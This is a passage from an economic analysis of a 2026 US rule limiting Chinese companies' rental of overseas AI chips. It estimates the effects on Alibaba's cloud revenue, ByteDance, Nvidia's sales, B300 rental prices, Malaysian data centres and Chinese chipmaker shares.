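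A lower target at Alibaba would eventually reduce demand for Chinese chips too. One gigawatt would run about 690,000 of Huawei's 910C chips at the power consumption SemiAnalysis estimated for Huawei's CloudMatrix384, ignoring cooling and other equipment. But Alibaba's target is global, and the part it drops may be mostly overseas data centres that would have used Nvidia's chips.

The table uses Wu's forecast for cloud revenue to estimate roughly what the shortage could cost Alibaba. It starts from the third quarter's 61.0 billion yuan and compares another year of 53% growth with Wu's forecast of 30–45%.

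| Growth over a year | Quarterly revenue a year later | Shortfall against 53% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 93.3 billion yuan | None |
| 45% | 88.5 billion yuan | 4.9 billion yuan |
| 30% | 79.3 billion yuan | 14.0 billion yuan |

At the bottom of the range, Alibaba would be missing almost as much revenue in one quarter as the chip spending Tencent may move in a year. The rule may not be the only reason, because 53% growth would be hard to sustain anyway. Still, the comparison suggests that the services Alibaba can't sell for lack of chips could matter more to it than the price of the chips.

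ByteDance is a private company and publishes no comparable accounts. In May, six months before the rule, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company was also giving domestic chips a larger share of the budget. Rising memory prices caused part of the spending increase, so ByteDance wasn't getting 25% more computing.

ByteDance doesn't seem to be short of funds either. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that revenue grew about 30% in the first half of the year and net profit fell less than 10%. In September, ByteDance was preparing to take a $29.6 billion loan from several banks, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The loan is more than six times Tencent's original Nvidia budget. If ByteDance spent even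 a quarter of it on AI chips, its choice of supplier would matter more to Chinese chipmakers than Tencent's.

Doubts about demand, which have little to do with the US, could slow AI investment by all three companies. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that Chinese companies earned about $10.7 billion from AI models, against the $139 billion invested, and that an official Communist Party publication warned about data centres without enough customers. Because investment has just doubled, its growth rate could fall sharply and still be positive.

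### What Nvidia could lose

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, or about $463 billion a year at that rate. Tencent's budget of 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, is roughly 1% of that annual figure, and half the budget is about 0.5%. Even the $13 billion in the high case above would be less than 3%.

Nvidia would lose less than these percentages suggest if the companies cut spending on rented chips. A Malaysian operator that rents chips to Tencent has already paid Nvidia for them, and part of Tencent's rent goes to the operator's electricity, staff and profit. If Tencent leaves, the operator loses income immediately, but Nvidia loses sales only if the operator then orders fewer new chips.

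Nvidia's exposure to Chinese demand could be much larger outside China than inside it, but the company's headline figures don't show this because chips for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, count as sales to the operator, whoever rents them. These sales presumably fall into a category covering AI clouds, industry and other businesses, which brought in $47.5 billion in the quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. As an illustration, if a tenth of that revenue depended on Chinese tenants, the exposure would be almost $5 billion a quarter, about twice the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China.

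Nvidia published its results the day after the rule came out. It forecast that revenue would rise 12% to $130 billion in the following quarter, but that quarter is a week longer, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%. Total revenue had risen by 20% in the previous quarter. The loss of Chinese tenants might explain some of the slowdown, and so might limits on how many chips Nvidia can get made.

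While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia should be able to sell the chips to someone else, because an operator that cancels its order frees them for a customer further back in the queue. In late November, a new order for B300s took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to Taiwan's *China Times*, which Stan cites in the article on rental prices.

### Data centres without their Chinese tenants

The operators have a harder problem because they can't easily move a building. Many in Asia are trying to sell buyers in the US and Western Europe the computing capacity they had meant for Chinese customers, according to Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for AI computing. On the company's index, the B300 rental price fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

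The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55. The drop may have begun before the rule was published, because Oracle's cancellation and Nvidia's limit on Chinese tenants both came earlier in November, and the figures can't separate their effects from the rule's. So far the price shows a market that has weakened but is far from collapsing.

Empty racks would hurt the operators far more than lower prices. For a data centre with 10,000 B300s, running all year:

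Full, at $7.72 an hour: $676 million in rent

Full, at $7.19 an hour: $630 million

Half empty, at $7.19 an hour: $315 million

The chip has become more expensive to buy in China while becoming cheaper to rent abroad, as one would expect if the rule was separating Chinese customers from the foreign supply. Downing reported on 9 November that a black-market B300 system cost $2.8 million in China, and by 25 November sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million for a server, though the two reports may not describe exactly the same product.

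Chip sellers have gone further than the rule requires by telling smaller cloud companies that they won't supply GPUs if any of the computing will go to Chinese firms, according to two people cited by CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). If sellers refuse even the small rentals that need no licence, the three companies will have more of their rental budgets to spend elsewhere. Thousands of B300s have also gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers.

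Malaysia has a lot at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

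Approvals had already slowed before the rule. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports 95.8 billion ringgit for the first half of the year. That leaves about 28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of 48 billion for the first two. One slow quarter could be chance, since a few very large projects can dominate the total.

American tenants may not fill the gap. Donald Trump announced in November that he would restrict US companies from building data centres overseas, although he hasn't settled the details. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimates that this could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity. It thinks a complete withdrawal by the big American cloud companies is less likely, partly because the US is short of electricity and some services have to run close to their users. The restrictions might push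 American companies to rent from local operators instead, if the final rules allow it.

### Chipmakers' shares

Shares in some Chinese chipmakers had already fallen by as much as 24.7% by 27 November, before the Reuters story, according to Radar Digital, which reported the drop alongside the Party publication's warning about underused data centres. The US limits on foreign foundries may also have contributed.

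The story came out on a Wednesday, so Chinese markets had three trading days that week to respond, but no clear reaction appears to have been reported by 6 December. Share prices would be a poor measure of who gains, because Huawei, which is likely to receive more of Tencent's money than any other Chinese chip supplier, has no listed shares, and T-Head has not yet gone ahead with its planned listing.
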